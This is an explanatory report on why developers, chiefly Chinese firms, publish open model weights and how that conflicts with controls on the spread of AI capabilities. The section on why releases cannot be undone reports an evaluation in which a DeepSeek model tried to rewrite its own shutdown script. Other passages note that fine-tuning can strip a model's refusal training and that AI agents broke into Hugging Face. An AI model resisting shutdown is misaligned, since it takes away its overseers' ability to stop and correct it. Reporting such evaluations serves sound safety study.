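# Open-weight model release as a business, and its tension with controls on the spread of AI capabilities

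## Open weights, and what it means to control their spread

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together they determine how it responds. Many of the strongest open-weight language models come from Chinese companies, which earn money in other ways, such as running the model on their own computers and charging for access. The US and Chinese governments both want the trade and influence that such releases bring, but they also want to keep certain abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, from criminals and rival states. These goals conflict because a developer that publishes weights can neither choose who downloads them nor take them back.

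### What a downloader gets

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares weights to dials. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the system can predict text and, eventually, write it. The result is a file, whose size varies greatly between models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file). Willison (2026), a programmer whose weblog tracks such releases, reports that it takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. A model that size needs specialised hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters and takes up 55.6 gigabytes. Willison tried a compressed 16.8-gigabyte copy, and considers 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a reasonably powerful laptop.

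The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers use the model through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets other software send requests to a model someone else runs and get answers back. Someone who has the weights can do more with the model than send it requests.

Users of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines. Their requests don't pass through the developer's computers, so confidential data stays in place and nobody outside can refuse the work. In July 2026, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, safety restrictions stopped some closed tools from helping with the forensic work. The staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, analysed more than 17,000 operations and contained the intrusion. This account comes from an alliance of companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, that campaigns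 for open models, and it appears in 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), a Chinese article on the summer's open releases.

Users can also change an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. People's Daily reported in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, and that the display maker BOE built a model for its factories on Chinese open models. The same freedom lets users remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, often easily, as Hedlin wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

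Anyone who has a model's weights can pass them on, altered or not. Some recipients are hosts, companies that run a model on their own computers and sell access to it. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Willison counted seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

A licence sets the legal terms for using open weights. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both borrowed from ordinary software, allow nearly any use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is stricter. If a company sells access to models, and it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Licences are enforced through contracts and courts, and they don't technically prevent someone who ignores the terms from running the model.

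### Open-weight is narrower than open-source

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download under various licences. Open-weight models are near the open end. Many researchers reserve "open-source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, so that outsiders can study how the model was made and rebuild it, though how much disclosure the term requires is still disputed. K2-V2, from the LLM360 project, is one of the few models that *Latest open artifacts (#17)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) calls fully open-source.

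Without the missing data, nobody can yet rule out that a developer has trained a model to give compromised answers in some situations. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the researcher Nathan Lambert believes many companies avoid Chinese models for this reason, even to run on their own machines, although he thinks the models are probably safe.

Chinese officials and newspapers usually say "open source" when they mean open weights, and People's Daily explicitly equates the two. Anyone reading a Chinese rule that favours open-source technology therefore has to check which one it covers.

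The labels "open" and "closed" apply to models rather than companies. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept it closed (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, it released a much smaller Qwen4 model under Apache 2.0 (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

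### Why nobody can undo a release

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it. Hedlin says there is no "kill switch". Deleting the file from Hugging Face removes only that copy. Something similar happened with a document from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. On 3 December 2026 it posted a policy on when it would and would not publish weights. The policy was gone from its website the next day, but *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), quoted it from copies that other people had saved.

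The policy addresses the control a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights. A company that serves a model through an API sees the requests, so it can notice someone planning an attack, close the account, or block a region. It can also use separate programs to filter the model's inputs and outputs. It can't do any of this for copies that others run from published weights. DeepSeek would therefore test, without those filters, every model it plans to publish, and would require separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights.

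A provider's guardrails can make a large difference to how a model behaves, and someone who downloads the weights would get the model without them. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. This result covers only one behaviour in one evaluation.

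Developers are also less able to correct an open model after release. They can replace a flawed closed model for every customer, but when they publish a better version of an open model, anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. The same is true if the old version has a dangerous ability that nobody noticed before publication.

This is why some developers wait before releasing the weights. In a staged release, they give access in steps, for example to testers, then to paying users, then to everyone. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) that they were on Hugging Face by 5 November. Until they were posted, Moonshot could still have decided to withhold them.

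### Two aims under one name

Proliferation control, a term from nuclear policy, here means any measure meant to keep an AI capability from spreading to people or states that a government does not want to have it. The term covers two quite different aims.

One aim of controlling their spread is to keep a capability from criminals and terrorists. They could not train a strong model themselves, so the risk depends on whether they can get one good enough for their purpose and whether they can use it unobserved. DeepSeek's policy lists four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. All four concern misuse or accident, and the list does not include a foreign government gaining an advantage.

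The other aim is to keep a capability from a rival state, or at least to make it slower and more expensive for the rival to acquire. A large state has engineers, money and some chips of its own, so it will probably develop the capability eventually. Here governments and companies worry about advanced chips and about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers of closed models, warned officials in Washington that Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale, according to 字母榜, which cites American press reports.

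Releasing a model's weights can matter a great deal for keeping AI capabilities from criminals and hardly at all for keeping them from a rival state. When a Chinese company publishes weights, the Chinese state gains no capability it couldn't already reach, but criminals anywhere can download the same file. Chip export restrictions may slow a rival's next model, but they don't stop a criminal from running an already public model on a laptop.

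Governments also worry about depending on a rival's technology, a separate concern that is easy to confuse with these. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Such an order protects the buyer but does not stop anyone else from having the model.

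### Four points at which a control can act

**Training.** A government can restrict the chips that developers need, or set rules based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Such a rule might set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of chipmaking equipment. These restrictions still affect Chinese developers. MiniMax, a Chinese company, mentioned "persistent compute constraints" when announcing its December 2026 model, M4, though it completed a model of 2.74 trillion parameters and runs it on Chinese chips.

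A **release limit** forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing weights. Some developers have set their own. In August 2026 Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). China's draft export rules would also cover open releases, but would give them an automatic licence, which officials grant almost at once when the exporter reports the export.

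Few people own the hardware to run a 1.56-terabyte model, so everyone else has to use a hosting company. A government could require hosts to check their customers, keep records or stop offering a particular model. Several of the companies that offered Kimi K3 on its first day, including Fireworks AI and Together AI, are American and so subject to American law. Rules for hosts would not affect people who run small models at home, because they don't need a host.

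Governments can restrict how a model is used. Laws against hacking apply whatever tool the hacker chose, and a government can bar its own agencies and contractors from using a model. Controls on use have to reach everyone who has a copy, whereas controls on chips apply to a few chipmakers.

### The companies, and the releases since January 2025

Five Chinese developers come up repeatedly in the debate. DeepSeek is a startup from Hangzhou. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes GLM, and MiniMax makes models of the same name. In the United States, Meta did much to popularise open weights with Llama in 2023, and its recent Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal device. Nvidia, which sells most of its chips to the AI industry, publishes the Nemotron models along with most of their training data.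 OpenAI has an open family, gpt-oss, but keeps its most capable models closed. Newer American entrants include Thinking Machines and Reflection.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 under the MIT licence, drew wide attention to Chinese open models. Its ability and low cost surprised investors, and Nvidia's shares fell in response, giving it the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Baidu, a Chinese search company that had argued for closed models, published weights in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July. In September, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best American open model, by early December 2025 on a leaderboard where users compare answers. They warn that developers can game such rankings.

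Open-weight releases became more frequent in 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.2 in June, and DeepSeek released the first V4 models in April. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind one closed model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In October the American developer Reflection released Beam, which Brand and Lambert consider the strongest American open model under a permissive licence.

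Releases were less uniform in the autumn. MiniMax published the weights of a mid-sized model in October (TechNode, *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model*, 2026). In December it presented M4 as a match for the best open models, but Artificial Analysis listed M4 as closed (IT之家, *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中*, 2026). The five Chinese developers stood as follows on 5 December 2026.

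| Developer | Newest open-weight model | Newer or larger model without published weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash (October version) | None announced | Brand and Lambert |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen4-Max | TechNode; Stan |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | None announced | TechNode |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.4, weights promised after "safety hardening" | Hedlin; Willison |
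| MiniMax | M3.1 Flash | M4 | TechNode; IT之家 |

### What the designer of a limit has to find out

Anyone who wants to limit such releases, or to judge a proposed limit, has to answer six questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What does the developer earn from a model it gives away? The money may come from its own API, or from a complement, a product that sells better when the model is cheap or free, such as cloud computing or chips.
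2. What would a limit cost the developer and the people who build on its models, and which of their objections survive a check?
3. What is the marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools? The answer depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.
4. What do the governments in Washington and Beijing want from open models, and whom can their laws reach?
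5. Which instrument fits: a condition on the release itself, or a measure at one of the other points that leaves release free?
6. What is left of the benefit if the other country's developers go on publishing?

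## Working out what a developer earns from a model it gives away

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still sell access to the model, but any host can download the weights and sell access at its own price. The developer's income then depends on how many users still buy access from it, and on whether it sells anything else that a popular free model makes more valuable.

### Selling access, apps and installation

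Z.ai earns most of its revenue from its API. In the first half of 2026, its developer platform brought in 825 million yuan, or 86.5% of its revenue, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). A year earlier, the share was 15.2%. Customers pay for each request or subscribe to the GLM Coding Plan, a package for programmers.

Users pay for a model they could download because running a large one is expensive and troublesome. Shao and Graylin (2026) argue in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* that a company that hosts a model itself needs GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), security, monitoring and maintenance, and that most users would rather pay someone else to handle these. The host may well be an American company such as Fireworks or Groq, in which case the model's developer may get nothing.

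Apps are harder for a host to copy, because customers pay for the whole product and a competitor with the weights would still have to build the rest. MiniMax sells the video generator Hailuo AI and the conversation app Talkie, among others, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that such products brought in 67.2% of its revenue in 2025. Its revenue has since shifted towards the API too. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that its platform and other business services made up 63.4% of revenue in that period.

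Z.ai used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines and adapting them. This work brought in 73.7% of its revenue in 2025, according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* of Knowledge Atlas Technology, the name under which the company was then listed. It is the closest equivalent in this industry to the business of Red Hat, which sells support and paid editions of free software. Installation work had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 48.8%, compared with 18.9% for the API. But Z.ai has deliberately cut back on selling software licences this way, and revenue from installation fell by a fifth in the first half of 2026.

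### When release pays

A developer earns more by releasing a model's weights when the added profit from complementary products and services exceeds the API profit it loses to other companies that host the model. The cost of training doesn't affect this comparison, because the developer pays it either way.

To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose a closed model earns its developer 100 a year. Suppose also that publishing the weights triples use, because the model becomes cheaper and available in more places, and halves the profit on each unit of use, because hosts compete on price. All the sellers together then earn 3 × ½ × 100 = 150. A start-up that serves 40% of the use earns 60, so it needs another 40 from elsewhere to match what the closed model earned. A company with a large cloud business that serves 70% earns 105, which is 5 more than before, not counting any storage,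 databases or other services it sells to the new users.

More generally, let *g* be the factor by which use grows, *m* the fraction of the old profit margin that survives, *s* the share of use that the developer still serves, and *C* the added profit from complements. Release pays if

100 × *g* × *m* × *s* + *C* > 100.

Without complements, the developer breaks even when *s* = 1/(*g* × *m*), which is two thirds in the example. The result is sensitive to the first two numbers. If use only doubles, the sellers together earn no more than the closed model did, and the cloud company earns 70 instead of 105.

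Outsiders can't observe *g* and *m* directly, but prices give some idea of the margin. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same score on a combined index of tests. Part of that gap exists because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software in general, not because of openness. Prices for open models can also rise. Z.ai's average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, a period in which it published the weights of several models. Demand for computing exceeded supply for much of that time, so other hosts had little reason to undercut it.

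### Clouds, chips and Meta's reason

Alibaba has the most obvious complement to a free model, because it rents out computers and people who build on Qwen need computers to run it. Joe Tsai, its chairman, has said that open source "will drive demand for AI", including demand for training and inference (running finished models). He distinguishes companies like Alibaba and Google, which sell everything from cloud computing to applications, from "pure-play model developers", which struggle to earn money from open models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), which quotes both remarks, reports that Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. It credits much of the growth to developers building on Qwen, but the figure covers the whole cloud business, including other customers who were buying more computing for AI, so Qwen's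 share of the growth can't be worked out from it.

A cloud provider also gains from other companies' open models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all integrated Z.ai's GLM-5 within 24 hours of its release.

Nvidia sells chips to nearly all cloud providers. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) names it the strongest contributor among the big technology companies and adds that developers optimise most models for Nvidia's GPUs. If free models lead more companies to use AI on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia earns money whether they choose its own Nemotron models or Qwen. This advantage is less secure than it was, because Chinese developers now release open models with explicit support for Chinese chips.

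Meta makes its money from advertising and had no large API business to lose when it published Llama, but its apps would need a good language model. If the only good ones were closed, their owners could charge Meta for access or dictate how it used them. A strong free model gives every company in that position an alternative. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, called open source "a defensive business lever" in 2023 and applied the idea to Llama, as Kotasthane and colleagues recount. Meta benefits by avoiding a cost, which never appears as revenue, and this is probably the hardest of these motives to measure.

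Kotasthane and colleagues attribute an aggressive version of the same strategy to Chinese developers. A free model that is good enough for most work limits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can charge, which leaves them less to spend on the next generation of models. That may well suit the Chinese state, but it is a weaker reason for a single start-up to release a model, since the start-up bears the whole cost of the release while all of OpenAI's competitors share the gain.

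### Taking back part of what hosts earn

A developer without a cloud business can use its licence to collect some of the revenue that hosts earn from its model. Moonshot's terms have become steadily stricter. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), had few requirements. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence requires hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot, and it applies at a twelfth of that revenue. Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to receive a share of the revenue.

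The size of that share is not known. On the first day, most of the seven hosts offering K3 charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. That would make sense if they were paying Moonshot for each token, but they might also have copied its prices because customers were willing to pay them. In the invented example, the other hosts earn 90 together, and the start-up would have to collect about 44% of that to fill its gap of 40. A contract also carries a risk that a plain download did not, because American regulators could block the transaction.

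MiniMax went further with its M2.7 model. According to BestHub, a Chinese technology site, the free licence covers personal projects, including programming on one's own machine, and non-commercial research. BestHub links the change to the cheap coding subscriptions that Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud had begun to sell on top of open models. MiniMax had paid for the training, and those three large companies were using the result to compete with it for the same programmers.

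A developer can also protect some revenue by delaying the release of the weights. Moonshot was the only seller of Kimi K3 from 16 July until it published the weights on 27 July. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If paying customers behave similarly, those eleven days would be worth much more than their number suggests, because they would include the peak in demand.

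The simplest way to earn money from open models is to keep the best model closed and charge for access to it. Alibaba has at times offered its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud while releasing smaller ones openly. Software developers can get to know Qwen through the free models and move to the paid one when they need more.

### Why scarce chips make release cheaper

American export restrictions limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, and developers still need chips to serve customers long after training has ended. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity"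 that other companies have already built.

A shortage of chips reduces what a developer loses by publishing its model, because it can't lose customers it was unable to serve. Suppose the start-up in the invented example has enough chips for only half the use its closed model would attract. It earns 50 if it keeps the model closed. If it publishes the weights, it still fills its machines, but at half the margin, and earns 25. The gap between the two is now 25, down from 40 without the shortage. The other hosts serve five sixths of the tripled use and earn 125, so a licence fee of a fifth of their profit would close the gap. If computing is so scarce everywhere that prices don't fall, the start-up earns the same whether or not it publishes.

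Kotasthane and colleagues reject the explanation that Chinese developers release their models openly because they are short of computing power. They cite industry reports that Chinese cloud providers have more capacity for inference than they can use, and they add that older chips handle ordinary inference well enough. They also point out that a shortage doesn't explain which companies release their models. Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese developer and releases the most models, while several start-ups that were short of chips first tried to keep theirs closed. Meta, which is under no export restrictions, published Llama.

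The evidence from 2026 goes against their first reason, at least for the start-ups. Z.ai reported that demand had exceeded its supply of computing since February, and by March it had raised its API prices by 83%. A country can have idle data centres while particular companies lack chips that suit their models. The second reason is better, and it shows that a company can want to publish weights even when it has enough chips. But Alibaba and Meta have that motive because they both have complements. Moonshot has no cloud to sell, and a company like that gives up much less revenue by letting others host its models when it is short of chips.

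That cost could return, because a developer that can serve all its customers cheaply has more to lose when someone else serves them. Z.ai says it now runs its models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, and that the cost of producing a token fell by 80% between the start of 2026 and the summer.

### Customers abroad who won't use a Chinese API

Some customers will not send confidential data to any outside company, particularly a Chinese one. Because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, these customers can still use the model, either on their own machines or through an American host that keeps their requests in the United States. Moonshot loses no API profit from this, since they would never have bought from it directly. Before the K3 licence, it gained reputation from them but no money. Z.ai has been exploring a similar arrangement, in which foreign computing companies would share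 revenue with it.

The distrust is far from universal. MiniMax earned 73.0% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China, and 60.8% in the first half of 2026. However, apps brought in two thirds of its total 2025 revenue, and people who make videos for fun have less confidential data to protect than a bank does.

### Money from investors, and researchers who want to publish

Publishing weights made some of these companies known. Interconnected reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Few people in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers there began using its open models, and the release of K3 made the front page of the New York Times. The later models were also much better, so openness may not explain all of the added attention.

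Investors have supplied far more money than customers have. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Z.ai and MiniMax released their most advanced open models at the end of 2025 and announced plans to list their shares soon afterwards. Z.ai's listing in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 raised about 4.5 billion yuan before costs, more than six times its 2025 revenue. MiniMax listed the next day and raised $619 million, nearly eight times its revenue. Moonshot, still private, had reportedly raised about $500 million by the end of 2025. Nobody can say how much of this money the companies owe to open weights, because investors were also attracted by fast-growing sales and general enthusiasm for AI. But if a well-received release raises the price of a share sale even modestly, the gain could exceed a year of lost API profit.

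State support may also matter, though observers disagree about how much reaches the developers. Kotasthane and colleagues describe cheap capital from state-dominated banks and provincial government vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cloud costs of training. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* counters that the state has spent heavily on chips but has barely begun to support model developers. Z.ai had 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit at the end of 2025. Such credit helps a company survive its losses, but Z.ai would have to repay anything it borrowed.

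Recruitment is the hardest benefit to measure. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and earns the company respect. Respect among researchers presumably helps a company hire them, especially if it can't match American salaries.

### What the accounts show

Press accounts usually report that in 2025 Z.ai lost almost $500 million on revenue of $107 million, and MiniMax lost $250 million on revenue of $79 million. The revenue figures match the companies' filings, apart from a small difference in exchange rates, but the loss figures are adjusted, and the full losses are larger.

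| | Z.ai, 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724m yuan | 954m yuan | $79.0m | $116.6m |
| Gross profit | 297m yuan | 252m yuan | $20.1m | $20.8m |
| Research and development | 3,180m yuan | 2,131m yuan | $252.8m | $296.9m |
| Loss | 4,718m yuan | 2,072m yuan | $1,871.6m | $358.0m |
| Adjusted loss | 3,182m yuan | 1,964m yuan | $250.9m | $293.0m |
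| Share of revenue from API and related services | 26.3% | 86.5% | 32.8% | 63.4% |
| Audited | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Source | Knowledge Atlas Technology | Z.ai | MiniMax | MiniMax |

China Daily (2026) converted Z.ai's 2025 revenue to $105 million. At the same exchange rate, its full loss was about $684 million and its adjusted loss about $461 million.

MiniMax's full loss includes $1,590 million that involved no spending. Before the listing, investors held preferred shares that they could ask the company to buy back, so MiniMax recorded the shares as a debt. When the company's value rose, so did the debt, and accounting rules required MiniMax to record the increase as a loss. The shares became ordinary shares on listing, and the effect has largely gone. Z.ai's accounts contain a smaller item of the same kind, 937 million yuan. The adjusted figures exclude these items, along with share-based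 pay and listing costs, and are the better guide to whether the business supports itself.

Z.ai and MiniMax both charge customers more than it costs to serve them, but the surplus doesn't yet come close to covering the cost of developing their next models. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent more than eight yuan on research and development for every yuan of gross profit, and MiniMax spent more than fourteen dollars for every dollar. MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash and similar holdings in June, enough to cover a little over two years of adjusted losses at the first-half rate.

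The move to selling API access has brought growth but lower gross margins. Z.ai's overall gross margin fell from 41.0% in 2025 to 26.4% in the first half of 2026 as API sales replaced installation work, although its API margin improved to 24.6%. MiniMax's overall gross margin fell from 25.4% to 17.9% as its API outgrew its apps.

These losses don't measure the cost of releasing models openly, because neither company reports its open and closed models separately, and a closed model costs just as much to train. The accounts do show that API sales alone do not currently pay for the models these two companies give away.

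### Why downloads are not income

Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that Chinese open models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year, more than the models of any other country. *The ATOM Report* (2026) follows a selected group of language models so that small specialist ones don't dominate the figures. It found that China overtook the United States in cumulative downloads in late July 2025 and had reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for the United States. In August, Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026.

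The last figure is hard to reconcile with the one before it, since Alibaba alone would have gained more than twice as much in half a year as all the Chinese models on the ATOM list had accumulated since the count began. The two counts probably differ in what they include. Alibaba has published more than 460 models, many of them small.

Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, chosen so that downloading a model split into many pieces counts only once. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that it does not remove automated requests or recognise repeat visitors. A test program that fetches the same model every night therefore adds 365 downloads a year, though it may serve no customers, while a host that downloads Kimi K3 once and sells access to it to thousands of companies adds only one.

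The most downloaded models are also not the ones that bring in money. Among models whose size is declared, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found no model from 2026 among the 25 most downloaded by August. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows that five small Qwen3 models had more downloads in December 2025 than all the models it tracks from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Yet Z.ai's API revenue over the following six months was 28 times what it had been a year earlier.

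Usage figures are a slightly better guide to income. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study of OpenRouter that found Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by late 2025. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and much of what they pay goes to the companies that host the models.

In 2025 Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that 80% of the start-ups he sees building on open models use Chinese ones. The figure excludes start-ups that rely on closed models, but it is often repeated as a claim that 80% of all American start-ups use Chinese models.

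### Whether these companies depend on openness

In April 2026, Chinese developers appeared to be giving up on open weights. Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its cloud, and Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk attributed the change to a need for money. It estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. It expected smaller open models to remain useful for winning customers abroad, while revenue from closed models would have to pay for the data centres.

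ChinaTalk was right that developers were short of money, but wrong about how soon that would lead them to stop giving away their best models. Large releases continued over the summer. After GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro on 13 August. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B the same day, the first time it had given away the weights of a model from its top "Max" tier, according to Lv (2026), in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*.

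Meta has changed course as well. In late 2025 the press reported that it might keep its next flagship model, code-named Avocado, closed. In August 2026 it published the small model Muse Glimmer and said it would release the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open models in a letter titled "The Future is Open". Meta's main business stayed the same throughout, so the value of open models as a complement to that business can't fully explain its decisions.

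A developer's position in the race may explain more. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in March 2024 that giving away a leading model would probably be irrational, but that laggards might do it. A model that trails the best closed ones earns little through an API, so its owner loses little by releasing it. After Moonshot published Kimi K2 in 2025, Yang took a milder view, saying that open weights don't improve the base model but do bring in customers, such as start-ups that train specialised versions for legal work. Z.ai goes further, saying that it needs the distribution that open source brings in order to learn from real tasks. It can learn that way from customers on its own platform, but it receives no data from copies run on other people's computers.

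Yang's first view implies that developers will close their models as they catch up, but only some have. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, three months after it first published a Max-tier model, Stan reported. IT之家 noted that Artificial Analysis listed MiniMax's December model, M4, as closed. Moonshot, by contrast, published the weights of Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world according to Xinhua, and by 5 November it had also published those of K3.1 Pro, TechNode reported.

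The rule for release partly explains this split. Giving away small Qwen models costs Alibaba little API revenue and attracts most of the developers who may later rent its computers. Few of those developers could run a giant model themselves, so releasing a flagship's weights would mostly help rival clouds. Alibaba still gave away Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B in August. Moonshot has no cloud capacity to rent out and too few chips to serve everyone who wants Kimi. It can collect fees from other hosts under its licence, but only if it lets them have the weights.

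## Working out what a limit costs developers, and testing their objections

A release limit can be expensive for a developer even if it only delays the release. If a regulator holds back a model's weights for three months of testing, the developer has already paid for the training, and its competitors keep working during the delay. By the time the weights come out, some people who would have used the model prefer a newer one.

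### What a delay costs

Suppose a model's revenue halves every *H* months from the day the developer completes it, because newer models take its customers. If the model could earn *R* a month at the start, it earns *R* × 2^(−*t*/*H*) a month after *t* months, which adds up to *R* × *H* / ln 2 over its whole life. A delay of *d* months removes everything the model would have earned before month *d*. As a share of the total, the developer loses

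1 − 2^(−*d*/*H*).

The starting revenue *R* drops out, so the share is the same for a large developer and a small one. If revenue halves every four months, a one-month delay costs 16% and a three-month delay costs 41%. The first month of delay costs the most because the model is worth most when it is new.

| Delay | *H* = 2 months | *H* = 4 months | *H* = 8 months | *H* = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
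| Half a month | 16% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| 1 month | 29% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| 3 months | 65% | 41% | 23% | 16% |
| 6 months | 88% | 65% | 41% | 29% |

These figures assume that the model earns nothing during the wait, which overstates the loss if the limit covers only the weights, because the developer can sell API access immediately. China's draft export rules would allow this because they don't cover API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If only 30% of revenue depends on the download, the loss from a three-month delay falls from 41% to 12% (30% of 41%). That is less than the 16% a developer would lose from a single month with no sales, so whether a limit covers the API can matter more than how long it lasts.

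Even 12% may be too high. While the weights are private, no other host can undercut the developer, so its API may earn more than it would after a release. Moonshot chose to be the only seller of Kimi K3 for eleven days, though no law required it to delay releasing the weights.

### How far to trust these numbers

The four-month figure for *H* is an assumption, because Z.ai and MiniMax don't publish revenue by model and outsiders have to guess *H* from other signs, such as release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro after about three months. A developer's own next model thus tends to arrive within four months. But some customers stay with a model they have built a product on, which would make *H* longer.

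The 30% is also invented, and the true share varies by company. Only 13.5% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from outside its API and related services. But some of its API customers probably first tried GLM as a free download, so the share that depends on release could be higher. For Alibaba, the calculation would have to include the cloud computing it sells to people who build on Qwen.

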